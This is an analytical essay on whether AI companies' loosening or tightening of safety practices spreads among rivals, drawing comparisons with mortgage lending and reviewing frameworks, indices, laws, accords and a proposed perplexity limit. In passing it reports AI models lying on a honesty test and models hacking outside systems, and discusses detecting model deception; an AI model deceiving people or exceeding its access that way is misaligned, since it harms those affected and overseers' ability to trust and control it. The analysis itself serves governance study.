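The biggest difference is that AI companies usually don't sell their risk. A mortgage lender could collect a fee and sell the loan to someone else, while a developer that releases a dangerous model still has its name on the product and can be sued. Releasing an open model is closer to a sale, because the developer loses control of the model once people download it. But mortgage investors had agreed to take a risk in return for payment, and they could have demanded more for carelessly made loans. The women whose photographs Grok altered had no such choice. An AI company may therefore bear more of its own losses than a mortgage lender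 did, while also imposing losses on people who never accepted any risk.

Rising house prices concealed many lenders' mistakes for years, and falling prices then exposed them together. AI has no equivalent of house prices, but a run of good results can mislead an AI company in a similar way. Suppose that a shorter testing window leaves each new model with an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster. A company would have an 82% chance of releasing twenty models without a disaster, and it might then decide that the longer tests had been a waste of time.

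Having fewer competitors makes it easier for AI companies to maintain restrictions than it was for mortgage lenders to maintain standards. One small lender's restraint made almost no difference to the mortgage market, whereas five AI developers can watch one another and hold back on condition that the others do. But a small number of companies doesn't guarantee restraint. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac dominated their part of the market, yet large lenders could use each as leverage against the other, much as the Pentagon could point to other suppliers when it negotiated with Anthropic.

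Anthropic still refused the Pentagon's terms, but the military was a small part of its business. Refusing to loosen standards was probably harder for Fannie Mae's executives, because the company was losing customers in its only business. Even in mortgage lending, competition did not make loosening inevitable. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission noted that "many firms and individuals did not participate in the excesses".

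Mortgage standards were also far easier to measure. Economists can compare the deposits, incomes and defaults of millions of borrowers, but nobody can do the same for AI safeguards. Zhu counted weakened commitments in safety frameworks, but that count doesn't show how much protection was lost. There is therefore no basis for claims that AI companies' standards have fallen as far as mortgage lenders' did. Better figures would help, but Clayton's excellent figures changed little because the companies that saw them could profit by ignoring them.

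Outside evaluators of AI models share a weakness with the rating agencies because both depend on the companies they assess. METR relies on developers for access, and OpenAI's staff had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol. But the rating agencies had much more influence, because some investors could buy only securities with good ratings. No AI company needs METR's approval to sell a model.

Safety ratings for AI might also make developers less careful if customers or governments came to rely on them. *Securitization, Ratings, and Credit Supply* (2019) models a market in which banks examine loans and sell them to rational investors. Public ratings lower the banks' lending standards and can lead to too much lending, even though nobody is deceived. More accurate ratings still leave people better off overall in most cases. That result may not carry over to AI, because the model counts gains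 and losses among banks and investors, while the worst harms from an AI system could fall on people who are neither its developers nor its customers.

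## Do tightened practices spread as readily as loosened ones?

Tightened practices have spread among AI companies about as quickly as loosened ones, and in one case to more companies, but rivals have usually adopted the tightened practices in a weaker form. Eleven companies followed Anthropic in publishing a safety framework, and by December 2025 the typical follower's framework scored about half as high as Anthropic's in an outside assessment.

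A fair comparison needs examples of both loosening and tightening that did not spread widely. Loosenings that spread make news, so a list based on headlines would leave out the ones that rivals declined to copy. The table below includes some of those, along with a tightening that hardly spread. A company counts as a follower if it later made the same kind of change, whatever its reasons.

| Change | First mover | Second and third companies | Followers | Copied version | Later reversals |
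|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Tightened:** publishing a safety framework | Anthropic, September 2023 | OpenAI after 3 months, Google after 8 | 11 by March 2025 | Mostly less demanding | Some companies weakened promises to pause |
| **Tightened:** stronger biological safeguards | Anthropic, May 2025 | OpenAI after 8 weeks, Google after 10 | At least 2 | Similar approach at OpenAI, less clear at Google | None known |
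| **Tightened:** government testing before release | OpenAI and Anthropic, 2024 | Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 | 3 | Terms mostly undisclosed | None known |
| **Tightened:** a senior officer for the safety framework | Anthropic, by May 2025 | No close match by December 2025 | 0 | — | None known |
| **Loosened:** limits on military work | OpenAI, January 2024 | Anthropic after 5 months, Meta after 10 | 3 | Narrower at Anthropic, broader at Google | None known |
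| **Loosened:** competitor clause added or widened | Anthropic, October 2024 | Google after 4 months, OpenAI after 6 | 2 | More conditions at OpenAI | Google removed its "may depend" sentence |
| **Loosened:** images of public figures | xAI, August 2024 | OpenAI after 7 months | 1 | Public figures could opt out | Stricter rules for OpenAI's video app |
| **Loosened:** sexualised companions | xAI, July 2025 | OpenAI planned erotica after 3 months | 0 | Never launched | OpenAI shelved its plan |
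| **Loosened:** ordinary campaign content | Anthropic, September 2025 | OpenAI kept its ban | 0 | — | None known |
| **Loosened:** any lawful military use | xAI, February 2026 | OpenAI after 4 days, Google after 9 weeks | 7 by May 2026 | Some companies claimed limits | OpenAI tightened its surveillance terms |
| **Loosened:** promise to pause withdrawn | Anthropic, February 2026 | None clearly in response | Disputed | — | None known |

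The second company followed within three months in two of the tightenings and within seven months in four of the loosenings. Neither tightening nor loosening clearly spread faster, and one more case could change the comparison.

The two changes that reached the most companies both had outside deadlines. Hegseth gave his officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" into the Pentagon's AI contracts. Most companies that published safety frameworks had promised governments they would do so by February 2025. These cases show that a powerful outsider can get many companies to loosen or tighten their practices, but they are weak evidence of what companies copy from each other.

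### Safety frameworks after Seoul

Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published safety frameworks before May 2024. Google published its own that month, according to its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), and sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to write them. Four more companies made the same promise later. By March 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, twelve companies had published frameworks, and IBM and Samsung had published something similar.

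The other six signatories, including Mistral in France, Zhipu (now Z.ai) in China and Inflection in the United States, had published nothing when Stelling and colleagues did their assessment, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, reported within weeks of the deadline that companies had fallen short of their Seoul promises. So a public promise to governments led most of the signatories to publish, but not all.

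METR checks each company's framework for nine elements, such as conditions for halting deployment or a schedule for testing. Across the twelve companies, it found 84 of a possible 108 in March 2025 and 89 in December, when it updated *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The number of frameworks with conditions for halting development rose from seven to eight, for example, and no element became less common. Some of the increase may come from METR reading the documents differently.

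Good practice appears to be spreading, yet Zhu found that most changes to existing commitments from late 2024 onwards weakened them. Both can happen because a company can add an element to its framework but word it vaguely. When xAI replaced its draft framework in August 2025, METR credited the new version with two additional elements, conditions for halting deployment and accountability measures, but no longer credited it with a testing schedule. Stelling and colleagues found that the same revision changed "would" to "may" in several places and dropped a commitment to have outsiders test xAI's safeguards.

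Google's September 2025 revision was similar. The earlier framework had defined one danger level for AI research partly by an example, a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace of progress. The new version replaced that example with a reference to "historical rates". It also replaced the names of the internal councils responsible for certain decisions with "appropriate governance function". An outsider would find it harder to tell from the new text whether Google had broken its own rule.

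Even Anthropic, the first mover, produced a less detailed version of its own Responsible Scaling Policy. It published this version, a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, shortly before California's SB 53 took effect. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, objects that the legally enforceable framework sets out levels of risk without attaching any binding safeguards to them. The Responsible Scaling Policy remained voluntary. Stelling and colleagues also judged that policy more comprehensive, and assessed it instead of the framework.

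### Biological safeguards in the summer of 2025

The second tightening was more burdensome than writing a document. On 22 May 2025, Anthropic announced that it was releasing Claude Opus 4 under its ASL-3 safeguards (Crouse, 2025, *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*). It added filters that check requests and answers in real time and block a narrow class of information about biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. It expected the filters to add only "moderate compute overhead" and to block some legitimate questions by mistake.

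Anthropic also used more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights, including a limit on how fast data can leave its systems. If the weights filled one terabyte and the limit were one megabyte per second (both invented numbers), a thief who had already broken in would need more than eleven days to copy the weights out, which would give the company time to notice.

But eight days before the announcement, Anthropic had narrowed the standard it was about to meet. ASL-3 safeguards no longer had to stop theft by employees with access to the systems that process model weights. Anthropic described the change as minor. A critic complained that the company had weakened the standard at the last minute so that it could meet it.

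OpenAI took a similar step eight weeks later, described in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (17 July 2025). ChatGPT agent can browse the web and run programs for its user. OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but treated it as High capability and switched on the safeguards for that level. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, presented OpenAI's approach as a model for other developers.

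Google's version came two weeks later, in the *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), but Google claimed less about the danger. The Decoder reported that the model might have reached an "early warning" threshold for helping people with few resources develop such weapons. Google did not conclude that the model had reached the danger level.

OpenAI and Google more likely added safeguards for the same reasons as Anthropic than copied it. The three companies' models were reaching similar abilities in the same few months, and each company had a framework that required it to respond. Anthropic did hope the other two would copy it, and published a detailed report partly to help other companies build similar protections. But eight weeks is a short time to design such safeguards from nothing, and OpenAI had been tracking its models' biological abilities for about two years.

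Adopting such frameworks was a practice that had already spread. If OpenAI had never defined a High level for biology, it would have had no rule to apply in July. That earlier tightening therefore probably did more to bring about the 2025 safeguards than any wish to match Anthropic that summer.

### Outside and joint testing

Outside testing has spread in several forms, so it is hard to choose a single starting date. Government testing has the clearest one, but officials' alarm over Anthropic's Mythos model may explain the May 2026 agreements better than the example OpenAI and Anthropic set in 2024.

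Companies' arrangements with outside testers vary in quality. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, compared nine companies in its *AI Safety Index* (2026) and placed OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because the company worked with many different testers. But OpenAI disclosed that some outside testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". OpenAI and Google DeepMind also pay some of their testers, which gives those testers a reason to stay on good terms with the companies.

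None of the twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed had promised in its framework to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. A company can therefore copy its competitors by inviting outside evaluators and still control what the public learns.

A company can delete a rule on its own, but joint testing, such as OpenAI and Anthropic's 2025 pilot, is harder to start because a rival must first agree to provide access.

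### What the scores of company frameworks imply

Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI measured how much of the best available practice each company had adopted. They scored twelve frameworks from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, OpenAI scored 33%, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, scored lowest with 8%. The median was 18%.

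They also calculated a "peer ceiling". For each criterion they took the highest score any company achieved, then combined those scores using the same weights as for a real company. Suppose three companies are scored on internal audits, a risk officer and emergency drills, all weighted equally. Halden scores 90% for its audits, Orrin 90% for its risk officer and Pask 90% for its drills, and each scores zero on the other two criteria. Each company averages 30%, but the ceiling is 90% because the highest score on every criterion is 90%.

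| Area | Peer ceiling | Best single company | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 75% | Anthropic, 49% | 20% |
| Risk treatment | 54% | Anthropic, 41% | 21% |
| Risk identification | 47% | OpenAI, 32% | 16% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 39% | OpenAI, 28% | 17% |
| Overall | 54% | Anthropic, 34% | 18% |

The gap is widest in governance, which covers who makes decisions, who can object to them and who checks them. Anthropic scored 75% for having a senior officer responsible for its policy, and no other company scored more than 25%. The Emirati company G42 scored 90% for its management risk committee, while most of the others scored zero. The chipmaker Nvidia promised regular safety drills. OpenAI and Naver each gave a board committee real power over safety decisions. If companies readily adopted one another's best practices, the median would be much closer to the ceiling.

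In risk analysis, every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept, so none had a strong practice for the others to copy. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the problem in governance is getting companies to adopt practices that already exist, while in risk analysis better practices may still need to be developed.

The ceiling probably overstates what a company could easily achieve, because taking the best of twelve scores also selects the graders' most generous mistakes. If every company deserved 25% on some criterion, but each had an independent one-in-four chance of being wrongly given 50%, at least one would score 50% about 97% of the time. Stelling and colleagues tried to limit such errors by having several researchers compare the scores.

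Smaller companies may also find it easier to make ambitious promises, because a company with less capable models may never have to act on them. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score came from outside the five leading developers. SaferAI also helped G42 write its framework, which came third. The scores measure published commitments, so a company with strong but unpublished procedures would score badly.

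### Grade changes in the 2026 index

For its Summer 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute looked beyond published frameworks and collected evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators in six areas, including safety tests, harm already caused and protection for whistleblowers. It also surveyed the nine companies, and five responded. Seven researchers and governance specialists then graded the companies against fixed standards, and the institute averaged their grades. Each grader decided how much weight to give the indicators within an area.

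If good practices were spreading, the weaker companies should have been catching up, but only Meta's grade rose, from D to D+. Anthropic stayed at C+, Google DeepMind at C and Alibaba at D−. Z.ai slipped from D to D−, while xAI and DeepSeek fell from D to F. OpenAI dropped from C+ to C in the institute's scorecard, with a score of 2.28, just below the 2.3 that marks a C+, though the institute still gives it a C+ elsewhere in the report. Mistral, new to the index, came last with an F.

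Fortune (2025) reported a similar divide in the previous edition, with three companies at C or C+ and the rest at D or D−. The gap between the top and bottom has since grown.

Some of the change in grades may come from changes in the grading method. The institute added two indicators, on serious incidents and military use, and neither is likely to raise any company's grade. xAI did not answer the survey this time, although it had before, and one reviewer was new. A company could therefore receive a lower grade without changing its safety practices.

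The reviewers also concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause. One wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". But for OpenAI, the reviewers pointed to the competitor clause, which it adopted ten months before Anthropic withdrew its promise, so the four cases are not a sequence that Anthropic started. OpenAI's framework also still includes its promise to halt work on a Critical model, so the number of cases depends on whether a promise with a new exception counts as weakened.

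### Changes that go unrecorded

Journalists are more likely to report a broken promise than a kept one. Fortune (2025) ran a story when Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro was about two weeks late, but hardly anyone writes about a card that arrives on time. When the index came out in July, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) led with the retreats, though it also noted Meta's improvement. A comparison based on press coverage would therefore overrepresent loosenings.

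Companies' own accounts have the opposite bias. Zhu's stricter count of disclosures implies that a company that weakened 100 commitments and strengthened 100 would disclose only 30 of the weakenings and 48 of the strengthenings. A reader relying on the company's account might then conclude that the framework had improved.

Companies don't announce some changes, and journalists don't report them. Open Terms Archive's *Toward a framework for classifying platform policy update disclosures* (2026) notes that internet platforms often change their terms with little or no direct notice. Gradual changes are even harder to record. According to Engadget, METR's director, Chris Painter, told Time that Anthropic's more flexible policy could have a "frog-boiling" effect, in which a company makes a long series of small allowances for itself.

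The Midas Project keeps a log called Watchtower of changes to AI companies' safety policies and of violations. Gallagher uses it to describe lapses at Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI but gives no total, so we can't tell from her account how often companies loosen their rules. Even a total would help only if the log recorded tightened rules as carefully as loosened ones.

With only five leading companies, a change can have at most four followers among them, and common causes affect all five.

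### The argument for asymmetry

Gallagher expects companies that write their own rules to "converge on the weakest rules". She cites the researchers Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who predicted in 2024 that companies would discard their safety policies once these became inconvenient, because investors would not tolerate the cost.

**Loosening brings in revenue at once and tightening costs money, but this fits only some of the cases.** It fits the Pentagon contracts well, since OpenAI won classified work within days of xAI. But OpenAI also adopted biological safeguards soon after Anthropic, even though they use computing power and turn away some legitimate users. And it dropped its plan for erotica, which had promised new revenue.

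Governance practices are even stronger evidence that money alone does not explain which tightenings fail to spread. A company can appoint a risk officer, or promise not to censor its outside testers, for almost nothing compared with the cost of training a model. Most companies have done neither. These practices take away leaders' freedom to decide alone. OpenAI's leaders, for example, can still overrule its Safety Advisory Group, and the institute's reviewers want that power removed.

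A company needs no new skill to loosen a restriction by deleting a sentence from its usage policy, but it may need more to offer what the policy now allows. Supplying the military's classified networks requires cleared staff and special versions of its models, and selling erotica only to adults requires a way to tell who is an adult.

Some tighter practices require difficult research. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee that a highly capable model will stay under control, and Stelling and colleagues found companies' safeguards against this risk especially weak, with a median score of 6%. But banks and nuclear power stations have had risk committees and internal auditors for decades. The gap between the best and the typical company is widest for these familiar practices, so lack of skill cannot be the main obstacle to adopting them.

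**Loosening is easy to copy, while tightening is hard to verify.** The evidence supports this premise best, with one correction. Companies can copy a stricter written policy as easily as a looser one, as the spread of safety frameworks showed, but it is hard to know whether a company follows what it wrote.

xAI's framework of August 2025 barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later, xAI released a coding model that had lied in 71.9% of cases. According to Gallagher, xAI explained that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. In February 2026, OpenAI rated a coding model High for cybersecurity but did not apply all the safeguards that critics thought its framework required, and it called the framework's wording ambiguous. Outsiders noticed in both cases because the companies had published the relevant results. They would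 have had no such clue if a company had quietly stopped using one of its hundred security controls.

A company can check that a rival has loosened a restriction by asking the rival's model for a picture or a campaign letter, but it can rarely check that the rival has protected its model's weights or left its evaluators free to object. A company considering an expensive safeguard therefore cannot be sure that rivals who announced the same safeguard have adopted it. In the four-company example, each company could see which of the others had dropped the ban. If they had been trying to restore it, each would have had to take the others' word that they were turning customers away.

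## What can stop one company's loosening from becoming the norm?

A barrier works best if loosening still harms a company whose rivals have already loosened. Public anger often becomes too diffuse to do this as more companies loosen. In the debt-collection example, a separate fine for each company would have stopped the sequence at Halden. Laws come closest to such a fine, but those that cover safety frameworks mostly require companies to disclose and follow their rules, and leave them free to relax those rules. The agreements that AI companies signed in autumn 2026 have no penalties. Protest has changed some individual decisions, but boards and trusts have no clear record of stopping a company from following a rival.

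### Laws that hold companies to their own rules

California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks, but each company chooses its own danger thresholds and safeguards and can later weaken them. If Halden deletes a promise from its framework on 1 March, it has until 31 March to publish the new text and a justification, and it can release a model under the new text before then.

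A company that breaks its framework, or makes materially misleading statements about following it, risks a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. In the third quarter, Anthropic earned that much about every eight minutes. A public finding that the company broke its word would probably do it more harm than the penalty.

The EU code of practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers under the Act up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. To fine a company that weakened its framework, the Commission would have to show that the company no longer assessed and reduced serious risks as the Act requires.

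OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework (OpenAI, 2026), published on 28 May, shows how a company can comply with both sets of rules. Any material change goes to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary "for oversight", a phrase that does not clearly give either body a veto. OpenAI also promises to review the framework at least once a year and to keep it "state-of-the-art", but its own legal staff oversee the process and decide which updates that requires.

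To decide whether a model gives novices meaningful help with biological or chemical weapons, OpenAI compares it with the tools available in 2021. This fixed baseline makes it harder for rivals' loosening to influence OpenAI. If Orrin releases a dangerous model in 2027, OpenAI's next model won't look safer by comparison.

OpenAI puts its more ambitious promises in its Preparedness Framework, which covers practices that "go beyond current legal requirements" and is separate from the framework it must follow under California's SB 53. The Preparedness Framework includes a promise to halt work on a Critical model, which has no explicit equivalent in the legal framework. OpenAI could therefore probably delete that promise without changing the legal framework. Anthropic had a similar arrangement, with its promise to pause in a voluntary policy, and SB 53 did not prevent it from withdrawing that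 promise less than eight weeks after the law took effect.

A law that forbids specific conduct, as the EU's nudification ban does, makes it harder for one company's loosening to become the norm, because a company can't make the conduct legal by rewriting its own policy.

### The White House Accord and the Paris Call

On 29 September 2026, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, along with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of controls. A company should monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent auditor to check it too, and have an independent committee of its board oversee all three.

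The accord covers all five leading developers, but it concerns how well a company's controls work more than how strict they are. Suppose Halden used to block all questions about making toxins and now blocks only those about the deadliest ones. If the new filter works as intended, an auditor can truthfully report that the control is effective. As Gan noted, the accord also sets no limit on speed.

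According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), Trump called the accord "morally binding". It creates no new legal requirements, though it mentions that lawmakers may eventually turn its measures into law. Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start". The companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards, so the accord's main value may depend on what those meetings produce.

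The Paris Call of 9 November sets out more detailed duties but covers fewer of the most important companies. OpenAI and Anthropic signed, but Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reported that Google, Meta, the United States and China did not. xAI is also absent from the official lists. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) named six governments and ten companies and invited others to join. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine governments, adding Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, and nine companies, omitting the Japanese developer Sakana AI.

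Developers that signed the Paris Call promise to disclose their models' abilities, limits and known risks. They must also be able to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use. Their promise on outside testing is much weaker. They will support it "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a company that already gives testers little time could argue that it is complying.

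The declaration's strongest sentence commits its signatories to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" set or recognised by national authorities. This commitment has force only where an authority has set such standards, and the US government, which has the most power over OpenAI and Anthropic, did not sign. The declaration has no penalties, no deadlines for developers and no shared limits on risk. The French safety group CeSIA complained that it lacks enforcement power.

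| Measure | Which of the five it covers | Main duty | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Probably all five | Publish a safety framework, follow it and justify changes | $1 million per violation |
| EU code of practice | All except Meta | Assess and reduce serious risks, and report changes to regulators | Under the AI Act, 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| White House Accord | All five | Four layers of controls and audits | None |
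| Paris Call | OpenAI and Anthropic | Disclose known risks, support some outside testing and be able to shut models down | None |

An agreement without penalties can still help if it makes each company more confident that the others won't loosen their restrictions. But it adds little confidence if companies can't check whether their rivals comply. The voluntary government review of new models has the same weakness, because the government has not published its terms.

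### A shared limit on capability

On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed something closer to a common rule, with limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) explains that companies would agree on a series of limits and put safeguards in place before each step up.

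OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested measuring the steps by perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text before the later training that teaches it to solve problems and act as an assistant. If a model typically gives the correct next word a one-in-eight chance, its perplexity is 8. Better models have lower perplexity. Companies could agree, for example, not to go below 6 until they could reliably detect when a model was deceiving them.

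Pachocki also published OpenAI's own figures. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he admitted that the figures give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but thought shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify this. On 4 December, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published his company's figures and wrote that he was "responding in kind". This is an unusually clear case of one company becoming more open because a rival did so first.

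However, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, doubted that a limit could be based on perplexity alone. He argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that companies could easily game it, and that a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that perplexity does not measure. If Halden reached the limit of 6, it could stop improving its model's predictions and use the resources it saved to teach the model to write code or run experiments, making it more capable without breaking the limit.

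Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how quickly models that anyone can download improve when perplexity is held constant. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on a general index of capability rose 52% as fast as those of the best downloadable models, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. A limit on perplexity could therefore at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models, especially if a limit left later training as the main way to improve.

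Halving the speed would still be a large change, so the measure could be useful alongside others. Companies would also need a way to check each other's figures. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a plan that might help. The plan would place outside evaluators from several organisations inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessors. If rivals did the same, companies would no longer have to rely on each other's own reports.

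### When competition law gets in the way

American antitrust law makes it hard for rivals to agree to slow down together. It prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and agreeing to delay better products could look like agreeing to restrict output. Felstead identifies output restrictions as one of four main antitrust concerns, along with fixing prices, dividing up markets and sharing commercially sensitive information.

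Good intentions are not a complete defence under antitrust law. In 1978, the US Supreme Court ruled against an association of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The association argued that cheap work would endanger the public, but the court refused to treat competition itself as the danger. AI companies could try to show that their case is different because they agreed only on specific safety tests, not to limit competition in general. A court might not agree, and a president's approval of their meetings would not by itself exempt them.

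Companies can reduce the legal risk by acting separately. If Halden announces that it will not pass a certain limit without better safeguards, and Orrin independently does the same, they have probably not made an illegal agreement. If their executives meet privately and settle on a release date, they may have. Kaplan describes Pachocki's limits as ones that each laboratory could adopt "individually", which is the legally safer approach. But companies that act separately can each drop their limits whenever they like.

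Anthropic asked the US government in 2024 for guidance on what safety cooperation the law allows. Felstead wants regulators to provide it, and suggests that Congress could adapt existing laws that protect information sharing and joint research. The cooperation Felstead wants to allow includes an agreed pause if models cross certain safety thresholds. Any exemption would need clear limits, because companies could also use safety meetings to coordinate prices or keep out smaller competitors.

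### What protest has changed

Staff pressure succeeded most clearly in 2018, when Google responded to protests over Project Maven by letting the contract expire and promising not to build weapons. That promise lasted almost seven years. An April 2026 employee letter opposing classified military work did not stop Google from signing its Pentagon deal the same day.

The 2026 letter had far fewer signatures than the 2018 letter and came very late. Google also had more to lose in 2026, because Maven was a small contract, while the newer deal was part of a competition among several companies for a large customer that had just punished Anthropic.

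OpenAI shelved its plans for erotica after staff, investors and advisers reportedly objected, and renegotiated its surveillance terms with the Pentagon after public criticism. In both cases, critics objected to a specific decision that OpenAI could still change. The company also gave up relatively little, since it kept the Pentagon contract.

A company can more easily ignore safety warnings that stay internal. Basu mentions a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. SB 53 gives some protection to employees who report serious dangers, and governments that signed the Paris Call promised confidential channels for whistleblowers. These measures help outsiders learn of problems, but they don't require a company to keep its restrictions.

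Customers who object when a company loosens a restriction can switch to a rival that has kept it. Some may have done so when Claude reached the top of Apple's app chart after the Pentagon dispute. Once every company has loosened the restriction, switching no longer punishes any of them, so protest is most likely to work early in the sequence.

Employees don't always use their power to push for caution. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless he returned, and he was back within days. The board had not accused him of loosening a particular restriction, but the episode showed that a board's legal authority may have little effect if nearly all the staff can move to a competitor.

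### Boards, trusts and contracts

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed a reorganisation that would have ended its nonprofit's control over the business. Former employees and civic groups objected, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware had legal powers over the nonprofit's assets. In May 2025, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. The company still removed its cap on investors' profits, so the critics won only a partial victory.

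The two attorneys general also secured a commitment that the nonprofit board's safety committee could halt a model's release. There is no public sign that the committee has done so. The same committee receives material changes to the Frontier Governance Framework.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can appoint a majority of the company's board, but the board approved withdrawing the promise to pause, and nothing public suggests that the Trust opposed it. The Trust isn't necessarily powerless, since its members may have agreed with the change, and later revisions gave it more influence over outside reviews. But directors and trustees hear the same argument as executives, that restraint achieves little if rivals go ahead. Fannie Mae's board initially chose to keep its standards but gave way within months.

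A contract can be harder to change than a policy, but only if someone wants to enforce it. For example, Google reportedly promised to keep DeepMind's technology out of military use, but the people with the most reason to insist on that promise became Google employees. Contracts with customers are even less likely to prevent loosening, because the customer is often the one asking for looser terms.

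A company could instead give an outsider a financial reason to enforce its promise. Halden, for example, might sign a contract to pay a charity $500 million if it releases a major model with less than thirty days of outside testing. The charity would then have a motive to check, and Halden would owe the same amount however many rivals shortened their own tests. No leading AI company is known to have signed such a contract, perhaps because companies have tried to stay free to loosen their promises.

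### Can a minimum become the level everyone sinks to?

Critics of common standards fear that companies will do no more than the standards require. In one small example, Microsoft now promises to discuss improvements to its framework only as often as the EU code requires assessments. OpenAI and Anthropic keep their legal and voluntary documents separate, which creates a similar risk because each company can weaken its voluntary promises and still truthfully say that it complies with the law.

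A legal minimum raises standards at companies that fall below it. Felstead notes that the EU AI Act does this in a coordinated way, so a careful company no longer bears the whole cost of precautions that its rivals can skip. The law has also added to OpenAI's commitments. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework restores a form of the persuasion risk that the company had dropped from its Preparedness Framework. It also counts an incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage as severe, a far lower threshold than the Preparedness Framework uses.

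A legal minimum can reduce some risks even if every company sinks to it. Suppose five companies' safeguards rate 80, 60, 40, 20 and 10 out of 100. A law then sets a minimum of 40, and all five settle there. The average falls from 42 to 40, but the weakest company's rating rises from 10 to 40. This could greatly reduce deliberate misuse, because attackers can look for the least protected model. Accidents could increase, especially if the company that fell from 80 to 40 had most of the users.

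The objection is therefore strongest when a minimum is low and the most careful companies serve the most people. A higher minimum would reduce the problem, as would requiring companies to justify any weakening of their own safeguards, even when they remain above the minimum. SB 53 already requires companies to justify material changes to the frameworks they must have under the law. Extending that duty to voluntary promises would make retreats easier to see, but it might also discourage companies from making such promises at all.
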